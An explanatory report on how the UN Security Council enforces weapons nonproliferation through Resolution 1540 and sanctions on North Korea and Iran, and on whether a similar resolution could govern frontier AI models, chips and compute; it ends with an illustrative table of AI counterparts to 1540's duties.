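# UN Security Council enforcement of weapons nonproliferation as a model for AI rules, and its limits

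## What can the Security Council order, and what does Resolution 1540 require of every state?

The United Nations (UN) Security Council has fifteen member states, and its decisions can bind all 193 members of the UN. Since the early 1990s it has used its powers against the spread of weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) look to this record because some of them want comparable rules for frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) and for compute (the computing power used to train or run AI). Unlike a treaty, which would bind only the states that joined it, a Council decision can also bind states that do not consent.

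### How the Council gives a binding order

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council impose measures ranging from sanctions to force. Under Article 39, the Council must first find that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. Lawyers call this finding the Article 39 determination. The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace". Ahlström notes that the Council has wide discretion in finding one in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a legal appraisal from about two years after the resolution.

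Once it has made the finding, the Council can choose measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade or diplomatic relations, or military action under Article 42. Article 41's list of examples is open-ended. Under Article 25, every UN member has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 that duty prevails over any other treaty. The Council uses "decides" for what states must do and "calls upon" for what it recommends.

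Under Article 27, a resolution of this kind needs nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. An abstention by a permanent member does not block it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council is working on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI or Article 52, but not when it is acting under Chapter VII. The voting rules therefore allow a permanent member to veto sanctions against itself or an ally.

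The Council has used these powers in two different ways. When it imposes sanctions, as it has on North Korea and Iran, it demands that one state change its conduct and orders all others to withhold goods or money until it does. More recently, it has also imposed general obligations on every state without naming a target. It first did so on 28 September 2001, just after the attacks on New York and Washington, when it adopted Resolution 1373, which obliges every state to take certain measures against terrorism in general. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) follows the same pattern and opens with an Article 39 determination that WMD proliferation as such is a threat to international peace and security. The Council had made similar statements before, including one in 1998, but that one responded to particular nuclear tests by India and Pakistan.

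### Where the resolution came from

Governments negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) mainly to stop states from arming themselves or other states. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention contains detailed duties to legislate against private persons. The Aum Shinrikyo sect's nerve agent attack in Tokyo in 1995 exposed this gap, but Ahlström observes that only the attacks of September 2001 put non-state actors on the diplomatic agenda.

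In 2003 investigators exposed a private network, led by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, that had been selling sensitive nuclear technology. Private suppliers were helping states, the reverse of the terrorist case. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* lists this episode among the immediate spurs to the resolution.

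US President George W. Bush had asked for a resolution in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2003. Amending the treaties would have taken years of negotiation and might have failed, and going through the Council was faster. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes how a US draft circulated among the permanent five for months from December before the ten elected members saw it. Nearly fifty governments spoke at an open debate on 22 April 2004, and the Council adopted the text unanimously six days later.

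The United States wanted Resolution 1540 to authorise seizures of WMD in transit. In December 2002, Spanish forces had stopped the freighter *So San*, which was carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, and the United States then let the cargo go because it had no legal ground to keep it. Other Council members refused to authorise seizures, and paragraph 10 only asks states to cooperate against trafficking in ways consistent with existing international law.

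### What every state must do

Three paragraphs carry the substance.

Paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540 forbids states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use WMD or their means of delivery. Ahlström reads this as covering money and dual-use goods as well as finished weapons.

Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of these things, and that also prohibit attempts, complicity, assistance and financing. Because the resolution requires laws, a parliament has to act in most countries.

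The expensive part is paragraph 3. It requires domestic controls over the weapons and over "related materials", under four heads:

- accounting for such items and securing them in production, use, storage and transport
- physical protection
- border controls and policing against illicit trafficking and brokering
- export controls, which extend to transit, trans-shipment, re-export, financing and end users, with penalties for violations

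Paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 covers proliferation to states as well as to non-state actors, whereas the first two paragraphs cover only non-state actors. A customs service that follows it should stop a shipment bound for a foreign government's secret weapons programme as well as one bound for a terrorist cell.

A footnote to the resolution defines a "non-State actor" as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities that the resolution covers. The test is authorisation, regardless of motive, so the term covers both a broker who sells centrifuge parts for profit and a sect that makes nerve agent. It does not cover a government's own weapons laboratory, so the nuclear arsenals of the Council's five permanent members fall outside paragraphs 1 and 2.

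"Related materials" are materials, equipment and technology that are covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or national control lists and could be used to design, develop, produce or use WMD or their means of delivery. The Council did not specify which treaties and arrangements are relevant, or whose national list counts. It relied for technical detail on lists that other bodies keep, some of which are informal groups of exporting states to which most UN members do not belong. That saved the Council from drafting its own list but left some uncertainty about what a state has to control.

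Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution alters states' rights and duties under the three weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. The Council chose not to override the treaties, although Article 103 would have allowed it to.

### The committee and its experts

To follow up on Resolution 1540, the Council created the 1540 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, and gave it a two-year mandate. The Council has renewed the mandate ever since. Most recently, in November 2022, it unanimously adopted Resolution 2663, which extended the mandate to 30 November 2032, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. A Group of Experts assists the committee.

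The committee mostly keeps records and helps states carry out the resolution. It collects national reports and, with the experts, keeps a table for each state, called a matrix, that compares the resolution's requirements with the measures the state has taken. It also passes requests for assistance to governments and organisations that have offered it, helps states write voluntary action plans, and visits states that invite it.

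The 1540 Committee does not carry out inspections. According to the Stimson Center, its experts have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted, and they may not advise a particular state on how best to carry out the resolution. They also cannot rank the requirements by risk, so a small customs service must meet all of them with no official guidance on where to start. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider preparing a technical reference guide. The committee approved its first one, on export controls, in September 2025.

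The permanent members disagree about how much freedom the experts should have. Under a no-objection procedure, any one member can block the experts' proposals. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2022), by an independent group that follows the Council's work, quotes a US complaint about "self-defeating constraints" found in no other Council body of this kind. Russia replied, in effect, that the committee must not become "an invigilator, controller or judge". The disagreement has slowed the committee's work. Fifteen months after Resolution 2663, the Swiss government told the Council, the committee had still not settled on a topic for one of the resolution's tasks because one permanent member was opposed. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), six of the nine expert posts were filled in March 2026, and the committee had no chair because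 Council members were still negotiating over who would lead which committee. The United States, which held the Council's monthly presidency, was due to give the annual briefing in the chair's place.

If a state ignores Resolution 1540, neither the committee nor the experts can declare it in breach with legal effect, and the resolution contains no penalty. Resolution 1887 (2009), reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), confirms that the Council determines whether a case of non-compliance with nonproliferation obligations threatens the peace. Punishing the state would therefore take a new Council resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

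The Council has preferred to ask states for overdue reports rather than order them to report. By April 2006, eighteen months after the deadline, a third of the UN's members had not reported. The Council responded with Resolution 1673, again under Chapter VII, which asked those states to report "without delay" but set no date. As Ahlström points out, the resolution's binding decisions applied to the committee, which had to increase its efforts.

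### What states have done since 2004

Nearly all member states have now reported. Only 59 met the first deadline of 28 October 2004, and 129 had reported by April 2006. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025) puts the total at 185, with eight states still to report. Thirty-nine states have submitted voluntary action plans. According to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4 (June 2026)* (2026), 157 have named a national point of contact.

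A report is a weak sign that a state has acted, though. The Council asked states to describe steps they had taken "or intend to take", so a state can report fully and have done very little. Having a point of contact is not a much better sign. When a survey in 2020 reached 105 of the 123 states that then had one, 34 replied, and many contacts were unclear about their role.

Ahlström sets out a measure-by-measure count of the laws from the committee's April 2006 report. The figures are twenty years old and today's levels are higher, but they show which duties states took up first and which they left undone.

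| Measure that states reported in April 2006 | States | Share of the 129 that had reported |
|---|---|---|
| Some export controls on WMD-related items | 80 | 62% |
| Legal framework for border control of such items | 77 | 60% |
| Penalties in export control law | 69 | 53% |
| Control list with chemical weapons items | 66 | 51% |
| Control list with nuclear items | 61 | 47% |
| Control list with biological weapons items | 59 | 46% |
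| Control list with means of delivery | 55 | 43% |
| End-use controls | 49 | 38% |
| Controls on intangible transfers of technology | 38 | 29% |
| Law against non-state actors acquiring means of delivery | 36 | 28% |
| Controls on financial services for such exports | 16 | 12% |
| Controls on transport services for such exports | 9 | 7% |

States did best on chemical weapons, which Ahlström credits largely to the treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and its own campaign for national laws. States mostly had no measures to report for requirements of Resolution 1540 that had no counterpart in an existing treaty. Many also relabelled old statutes, and some of the "security" measures they listed were occupational health or environmental rules. The committee pointed out that ordinary export control law did not by itself satisfy paragraph 2.

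More than half of the 62 states that had not reported were in Africa, and many of the others were small Pacific islands. Thorough implementation was mostly confined to members of the export control clubs, which had such laws anyway. Some governments saw no need to control materials they did not possess. The committee answered that the duty binds every state, since other people's goods can pass through an uncontrolled port. Lack of know-how also hindered implementation. APLN's *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*, from a network of Asia-Pacific policy figures, relays the criticism that many developing countries new to export control would have no idea what to enact.

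The Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* describes progress since then as steady but slow. For example, twenty-two years after the resolution made export controls compulsory, six of the eleven members of the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN have national legislation on them, according to UNODA. The committee is updating its matrices for a comprehensive review that it must finish by December 2027.

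### Did the Council make itself a legislature?

Most speakers at the open debate in April 2004 supported the aim of Resolution 1540, but most also had reservations about the method. States normally take on duties by signing and ratifying treaties. With this resolution, the Council's fifteen members were writing permanent rules for all 191 UN member states, and any of the five permanent members could veto later changes. India objected to the Council's habit of assuming "new and wider powers of legislation" and asked who would monitor the monitors. Some delegations also raised the constitutional concern that their parliaments would have an international duty to pass certain laws before having any part in accepting that duty.

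Reaching Critical Will reports that at a second debate in 2007, after the resolution had passed, Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role and Cuba attacked what it called "deliberately ambiguous provisions". Both countries, along with Iran and South Africa, also argued that the new zeal for nonproliferation was sidelining disarmament. The resolution's wording gave them a basis for this argument, since paragraph 8 promotes the treaties as barriers to proliferation but leaves out the part under which nuclear powers are to disarm.

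The objection is not very strong legally. Some lawyers hold that Chapter VII allows the Council to act only on a specific situation, but that limit fits the Council's past practice better than the wording of Article 39. Others note that the Charter gives the Council only an advisory role in regulating armaments generally. That would be a serious problem if Resolution 1540 capped states' own arsenals, but it does not. Ahlström concludes that nothing in the Charter puts the resolution manifestly beyond the Council's powers, but leaves open whether legislating in this way is legitimate or effective.

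Defenders also have political replies. The vote was unanimous, and the Council's elected members at the time included Algeria, Brazil and Pakistan, Khan's own country. Later Councils with different members have kept renewing the committee. States also have wide discretion in how they comply. They legislate "in accordance with their national procedures" and judge for themselves which measures are "appropriate" and "effective".

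A unanimous vote by the Council's fifteen members does not show that the other 176 states consented, so the first reply is weaker than it sounds. What states have done since is better evidence. In 2006 Ahlström suggested treating implementation as a rough test of whether states had accepted the resolution, and found acceptance far from universal, with about a third of them silent. The same test gives a much more favourable result today. But the latitude that made the resolution acceptable also makes it hard to break, because it is difficult to call a weak law a violation if each government decides what counts as an appropriate law.

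### Did it prevent proliferation?

In a March 2026 statement to the Council, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan called the resolution the "only universal, legally-binding instrument" that obliges states to keep these weapons from non-state actors. Her claim is about legal coverage, and counts of reports and statutes cannot show whether the resolution has kept weapons out of anyone's hands.

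To show that the resolution worked, one would need cases where someone tried to get a weapon and failed because of a control that would not have existed without the resolution. Governments often keep such cases secret. The controls also overlap with the treaties, export control groups, ordinary intelligence work and the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led effort begun in 2003 to intercept suspect cargo. Very few groups had seriously attempted to get mass-casualty weapons before 2004, so few attempts since then would be expected even without the resolution.

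Failures are easier to see. In 2016 UN and chemical weapons investigators concluded that Islamic State had used sulfur mustard in the Syrian town of Marea in 2015. Universal legal duties therefore did not prevent every acquisition. The case is poor evidence of how those duties work under a functioning government, because the group held territory that Syria and Iraq had lost, where neither government could enforce a ban. Ahlström thought that only a direct survey of compliance and the reasons for non-compliance could show whether the resolution had achieved its purpose. The 2027 review will draw on information that governments submit about themselves.

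## What happened when the Council enforced nonproliferation against North Korea and Iran?

Resolution 1540 relies on governments to police private people. When a government is itself building the weapons, the Council turns to sanctions. Such cases usually start at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. If a state does not cooperate, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors, where no country has a veto, can vote to find it in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The Council can then act but is not obliged to.

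The Council imposed sanctions on Iran within a year of the Board's report. With North Korea it took more than thirteen.

| State | IAEA Board's report to the Council | First Council resolution in response | First sanctions | Delay from first report to sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993, and again in February 2003 | Resolution 825, May 1993 | Resolution 1718, October 2006 | 13 years 6 months |
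| Iran | February 2006 | Resolution 1696, July 2006 | Resolution 1737, December 2006 | 10 months |

Diplomacy accounts for much of the delay in sanctioning North Korea. The United States negotiated a freeze on the country's plutonium production in 1994, and the deal held until 2002. North Korea then left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Council imposed no sanctions until after the country tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The Council therefore had to persuade North Korea to give up a weapon it already had, whereas Iran had no weapon when the Council first sanctioned it.

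### Sanctions on North Korea, 2006 to 2017

Resolution 1718 banned selling North Korea arms, or goods and technology useful for WMD programmes. By December 2017 the Council had passed ten sanctions resolutions, by the count of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests and repeatedly launched ballistic missiles. Six of the ten resolutions date from 2016 and 2017, when the Council moved from restricting weapons parts to restricting the economy as a whole. According to the Reuters correspondent Nichols, it banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, lead, textiles and seafood, and capped fuel imports. Resolution 2397, the last of the ten, set the yearly caps at 4 million barrels of crude oil and 500,000 barrels of refined products. It also required states to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019.

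China and Russia voted for all of this. In a briefing, the chair of the committee overseeing the measures called them the most comprehensive UN sanctions then in place (United Nations, 2024).

### The Panel of Experts

That committee, the 1718 Committee, consists of all fifteen Council members. In 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, the Council gave it a team of investigators, the Panel of Experts. The Panel had eight members, appointed by the UN Secretary-General. It always included a national from each of the Council's five permanent members, as well as from Japan and South Korea. Green, Gowan and Ungar (2024), in *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*, count twenty reports over the Panel's lifetime, the last of them 615 pages long.

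The experts specialised in weapons, finance, and air and sea transport. They analysed what governments sent them, made their own inquiries, and proposed people and companies for the sanctions list. All UN members had to supply information, but only a few dozen did so regularly, according to *Sanctions Regime on North Korea Weakens Further* (2024), an analysis from PISM, a Polish foreign affairs institute. Banks and insurers used the experts' reports to decide whose assets to freeze.

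Many of the UN Panel of Experts' findings concerned shipping. One of its earlier reports describes tankers that passed refined fuel from ship to ship in several stages and changed their meeting points to avoid detection. In that reporting period, North Korea acquired 14 more vessels and kept exporting coal at sea. At the time of its final report, the Panel was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies. *Russia's Veto* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the same figure. PISM puts the thefts between 2017 and 2023 at $3 billion.

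China and Russia made the Panel's work harder. Their experts on the Panel routinely disputed colleagues' evidence, and in 2021 the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes to a report. According to PISM, the two governments also limited the Panel's funding and imposed administrative restrictions that hampered investigations on their territory. Even so, Green and colleagues report that most states accepted the findings as impartial and reliable.

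### The vetoes of 2022 and 2024

The permanent members had increasingly disagreed over North Korea since talks between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un failed in 2019. China and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions, while the three Western members wanted to tighten them. On 26 May 2022, after a series of missile launches, thirteen Council members voted for a US draft resolution with further restrictions. China and Russia vetoed it, the first time they had blocked sanctions on North Korea. Both still voted to renew the Panel's mandate in March 2022 and March 2023.

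Russia vetoed the next renewal on 28 March 2024. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained.

Russia's ambassador argued that the sanctions were losing their relevance, had brought neither disarmament nor dialogue, and were a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans. He also objected that they had no end date, and China agreed that sanctions should not be indefinite. The ambassador also accused the Panel of recycling biased Western material, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*.

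The sanctions on North Korea run until the Council votes to lift them, so the United States can keep them in place with its veto. Russia offered to renew the Panel's mandate if the sanctions also expired every year unless the Council renewed them, which would have let Russia end them with its own veto. The United States refused. The Panel's mandate already expired every year, so Russia could end it alone by vetoing the renewal.

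Other members accused Russia of protecting its own purchases of arms from North Korea, which UN sanctions forbid to export weapons. The United States pointed out that the Panel had begun reporting on Russian violations the previous year. South Korea's representative compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". Russia called the allegations unfounded.

The evidence mostly supports the accusers. Russia had objected to the sanctions for several years, yet it had twice agreed to renew the Panel after invading Ukraine. The new factor by 2024 was the arms trade. CSIS cites more than 10,000 containers of North Korean military equipment and munitions bound for the war. In April 2024, three Panel members went to Ukraine and concluded that debris from a missile that had hit Kharkiv was North Korean, according to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024).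 A year later, Russia and North Korea officially confirmed North Korean military support for Russia. Closing the Panel also did not help the ordinary North Koreans whom Russia's ambassador had mentioned, because every sanction stayed in force and the Panel itself had recommended humanitarian relief.

### What ended, and what replaced it

The Panel stopped work on 30 April 2024. States must still apply the sanctions (Davenport, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, 2024), and the 1718 Committee still exists. It amended an entry on its sanctions list as recently as 13 November 2026, according to a UN notice reproduced in *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026). But the committee works by consensus, so Russia or China can stop it from even inviting a speaker.

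In October 2024 eleven governments set up a substitute outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Three of them, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, are permanent members of the Council. The other eight are Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Its reports so far have covered three subjects:

- **Arms trade with Russia (May 2025).** North Korea sent Russia up to 9 million shells and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, by the figures in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia received at least 100 ballistic missiles from North Korea last year* (2025). Russia sent back air defence systems and far more refined fuel than the cap allows.
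- **Hacking and IT workers (October 2025).** North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion from one cryptocurrency exchange, as The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025) relates.
- **Workers abroad (September 2026).** Between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, years after the deadline to send them home. Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

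In its covering letter to the Council, United Nations' *Letter dated 29 May 2025* (2025), the team said that it "does not replace the Panel". It has no Council mandate, so states have no duty to answer its questions, and it relies on open sources and what its member governments choose to share. It has no Chinese or Russian members. Arnold, a former Panel member quoted in RUSI's *New body to monitor North Korea sanctions enforcement faces doubts about legitimacy* (2024), predicted that the states most exposed to North Korean evasion would be the most likely to doubt the team.

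A former coordinator of the Panel takes the opposite view in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024), arguing that monitors could work better outside the UN, away from its deadlock and "bureaucratic timidity". The labour report partly supports this. It describes a Russian student visa scheme that disguises workers as students, and North Koreans building military drones in Russian factories. A Russian member of the old Panel would have contested these findings. But most of the workers are in China, which has no reason to act on a report by a group it opposed from the outset.

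### Did the North Korea sanctions achieve anything?

The Council's enforcement did not disarm North Korea. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 the country had about 50 nuclear warheads and enough fissile material for up to 40 more. North Korea tested more than 100 ballistic missiles between January 2021 and May 2024.

Whether the sanctions slowed North Korea's programme is harder to judge. According to Green and colleagues, South Korean officials believe they did, giving South Korea time to build up its defences. The US ambassador to the UN made a similar claim in 2024. Both governments had championed the sanctions, so their claims are weak evidence on their own. The Panel's last report provides better evidence. It found that North Korea was making more of its own missile equipment but probably still depended on foreign suppliers for some of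 the materials in solid rocket fuel, which it needed in large volumes. Having to smuggle in these materials makes them more expensive and slower to obtain, but nobody has reliably estimated the delay to the programme.

Enforcement has weakened since. In June 2026, a Seoul human rights group found that banned coal and mineral exports had rebounded through a shipping network that uses China and Russia (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). The group links this to the absence of UN oversight. That may be part of the explanation, but North Korea also exported coal while the Panel was monitoring it, and China and Russia's willingness to trade probably matters more than UN monitoring.

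### Sanctions on Iran and the 2015 deal

In 2006, the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work, including uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for the core of a bomb. Iran refused and continued enriching uranium despite sanctions that the Council imposed in stages up to Resolution 1929 in June 2010. The sanctions covered nuclear and missile technology, conventional arms, and the assets and travel of listed people and companies.

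In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and conditionally terminated the six earlier Council resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme.

The Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. The negotiators therefore wrote a procedure into paragraph 11 of the resolution that became known as snapback. UN News (2025) sets out how it works:

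1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. Within 30 days, the Council must vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If the Council does not adopt that draft, the old sanctions return automatically.

Permanent members can normally veto sanctions. Under snapback, the Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so France, the United Kingdom or the United States could restore the sanctions with a veto, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop them. Russia and China had both voted for this arrangement in 2015.

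### Snapback in use

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began breaching the deal's limits in 2019 and later restricted inspectors. In June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The snapback procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered it on 28 August, while offering to extend the deadline if Iran would resume talks with the United States, meet its safeguards obligations and address its stock of highly enriched uranium.

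The Council voted on 19 September on whether to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. With only four of the nine votes it needed, the draft would have failed even without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months, and lost by the same count. The sanctions returned on 27 September. They include an arms embargo, limits on ballistic missiles, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on transfers of nuclear technology, according to Massoud's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025).

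Russia and China refused to accept the result. Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the UN's *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia holds that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October and that this removed the Iranian nuclear question from the Council's agenda. Western governments and the European Union hold that the sanctions bind every UN member.

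Snapback also formally revived the Council's Iran sanctions committee and a panel of experts to monitor compliance, but the Council never approved the experts the Secretary-General proposed. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a US draft to extend the panel's mandate. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The United States said it would now concentrate on getting a chair appointed for the committee and updating the list of sanctioned people and companies, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Snapback allowed the sanctions to be restored without a vote that Russia or China could block, but it did not protect the monitoring panel from their vetoes.

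Eight days before that veto, the IAEA Board had reported Iran to the Council again, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and both can veto any new measures. Council action is therefore unlikely, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025 and cannot verify what has become of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, has said that this could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). By September 2026 the United States and Iran had been at war for more than six months.

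### Did pressure bring Iran to negotiate?

Iran is better evidence than North Korea that sanctions work. After rejecting the Council's demands for nine years, it agreed in 2015 to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium. It did so in exchange for relief from sanctions, so the sanctions must have been hurting it.

The Council's sanctions caused only part of that cost. They mostly targeted weapons, nuclear goods, and listed people and companies. From 2012 the United States and the European Union went much further and cut Iran off from oil buyers and banks, which hurt its economy far more. The Council's resolutions made those wider measures easier to justify to other governments, which may have been the resolutions' main contribution.

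China's representative blamed the deal's collapse on the United States, which had deprived Iran of the promised economic benefits. The timing supports at least part of this, because Iran began to exceed the deal's limits only after the United States reimposed sanctions. The sanctions seem to have been most useful as something to trade away, and they lost that use once Iran could no longer count on relief.

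The return of the UN sanctions in 2025 has so far won no comparable concession. Iran responded by moving to suspend a new inspection agreement it had signed with the IAEA that month. But the bombing three months earlier had already given Iran a reason to keep inspectors out, and a war followed in 2026, so there is no way to tell what the restored sanctions would have done by themselves.

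## Could a resolution like 1540 keep dangerous AI from non-state actors?

The sanctions on North Korea and Iran targeted governments, but much of the concern about AI and weapons is about private people, such as a small group that gets a model's help in making a pathogen. Resolution 1540 is the closer precedent for these cases because it already requires states to outlaw what such a group would be doing. It is less clear whether the Council could also make states control AI models and chips the way they control centrifuge parts.

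### What the resolution already covers

The national bans that Resolution 1540 requires apply whether a group learned its methods from a textbook, a hired microbiologist or a chatbot. Someone who knowingly adapted a model for the group would also be committing an offence. A company that did not know its model was being used to help the group probably would not be, because most criminal laws require an accomplice to know what they are assisting.

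This limits what a new ban could add. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026). He also proposed systems for evaluating frontier AI and verifying states' commitments, common standards for testing models, and a way to notify other countries of serious incidents (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

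The ban alone would mostly repeat existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its member states to develop such weapons by any means, and Resolution 1540 covers non-state actors. But the convention provides no way to verify compliance, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded its members in December 2026 (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). A ban on AI-assisted development would have the same weakness unless it included testing and verification, the parts of Amodei's list that governments would find harder to accept. The narrow ban could still be a useful start, since governments would have agreed on a purpose and could add testing duties later.

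### Could a model or a chip be a controlled item?

Resolution 1540 requires controls on WMD, their "means of delivery" and "related materials". It defines means of delivery as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver WMD and are "specially designed for such use". Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, concludes that an AI system could count as a means of delivery if it were autonomous and built to deliver WMD. Punzi thinks the resolution leaves out dual-use AI, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, and wants the Council to expand the resolution to cover AI explicitly.

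Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, takes the stricter view that AI can improve a delivery system but is never one itself, and that "related materials" has always meant things like toxins, chemical precursors and specialised equipment. Nicolini adds that states have never treated AI as covered.

Both readings seem narrower than the text, since "related materials" can include dual-use technology. An AI model could therefore qualify if governments put it on a control list because it could be used for WMD. Existing lists provide little basis for this so far. Nicolini notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, has tried to regulate intrusion software but does not cover AI algorithms.

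Nicolini's main example is a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone that, according to a 2021 report by UN experts, might have selected and attacked targets in Libya without human control. That finding remains contested. Nicolini points out that Resolution 1540 did not cover the incident, but this is because the Kargu-2 is a conventional weapon, which the resolution would not have covered even under human control.

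Writing a control list for AI would be difficult. Kim's article on export controls under Resolution 1540, *Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the four things a licensing authority weighs: the item, its destination, its stated end use and its end user.

The item to be controlled is hard to define because AI is a set of techniques used in every industry. In 2020 the United States introduced controls on software for analysing geospatial imagery, and one criterion was the use of a deep convolutional neural network. Companies objected that this only described a common method for classifying images. The stated end use is also a poor guide, because a buyer can retrain a civilian model for military work with a modest amount of new data. Kim cites researchers who adapted a daytime surveillance model to night-time infrared images without the original training data. The destination also matters less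 when a buyer can receive software by email or rent AI chips through a cloud service.

The remaining option is to restrict exports based on who the end user is. Governments broadly agree about prominent terrorist organisations, but they judge other users according to their own security interests. A country whose laboratory is refused a licence may conclude that the exporter sees it as a rival. Kim warns that such controls could gradually shift Resolution 1540's focus from non-state actors to states, a shift some governments already feared in 2004.

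### The three duties, rewritten for AI

Nobody appears to have published a draft of a 1540-style resolution on AI. Nicolini comes closest, outlining two options. One is to amend Resolution 1540, which Nicolini thinks would avoid the politics of negotiating a new text. That is doubtful, because the Council can only change the resolution by adopting another one, subject to the same vetoes. The other is a separate resolution on emerging technologies that would, among other things, require states to control access to cloud services for training AI and create international oversight of private developers.

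Writers on AI governance more often look to precedents other than Resolution 1540. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists bodies as varied as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the physics laboratory CERN. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) finds its strongest models in the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, both of which use inspectors.

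The wording below is only an illustration of what a resolution copied from 1540 might require.

| Duty in Resolution 1540 | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Give no support to non-state actors seeking WMD | Give no models, chips or compute to non-state actors planning mass-casualty attacks |
| Prohibit their activities in national law | Make it a crime to use AI for such attacks, to steal model weights for them, or to assist or finance either |
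| Account for, secure and control the export of related materials | Secure the weights of frontier AI models, keep track of advanced chips, and license exports and large cloud rentals |

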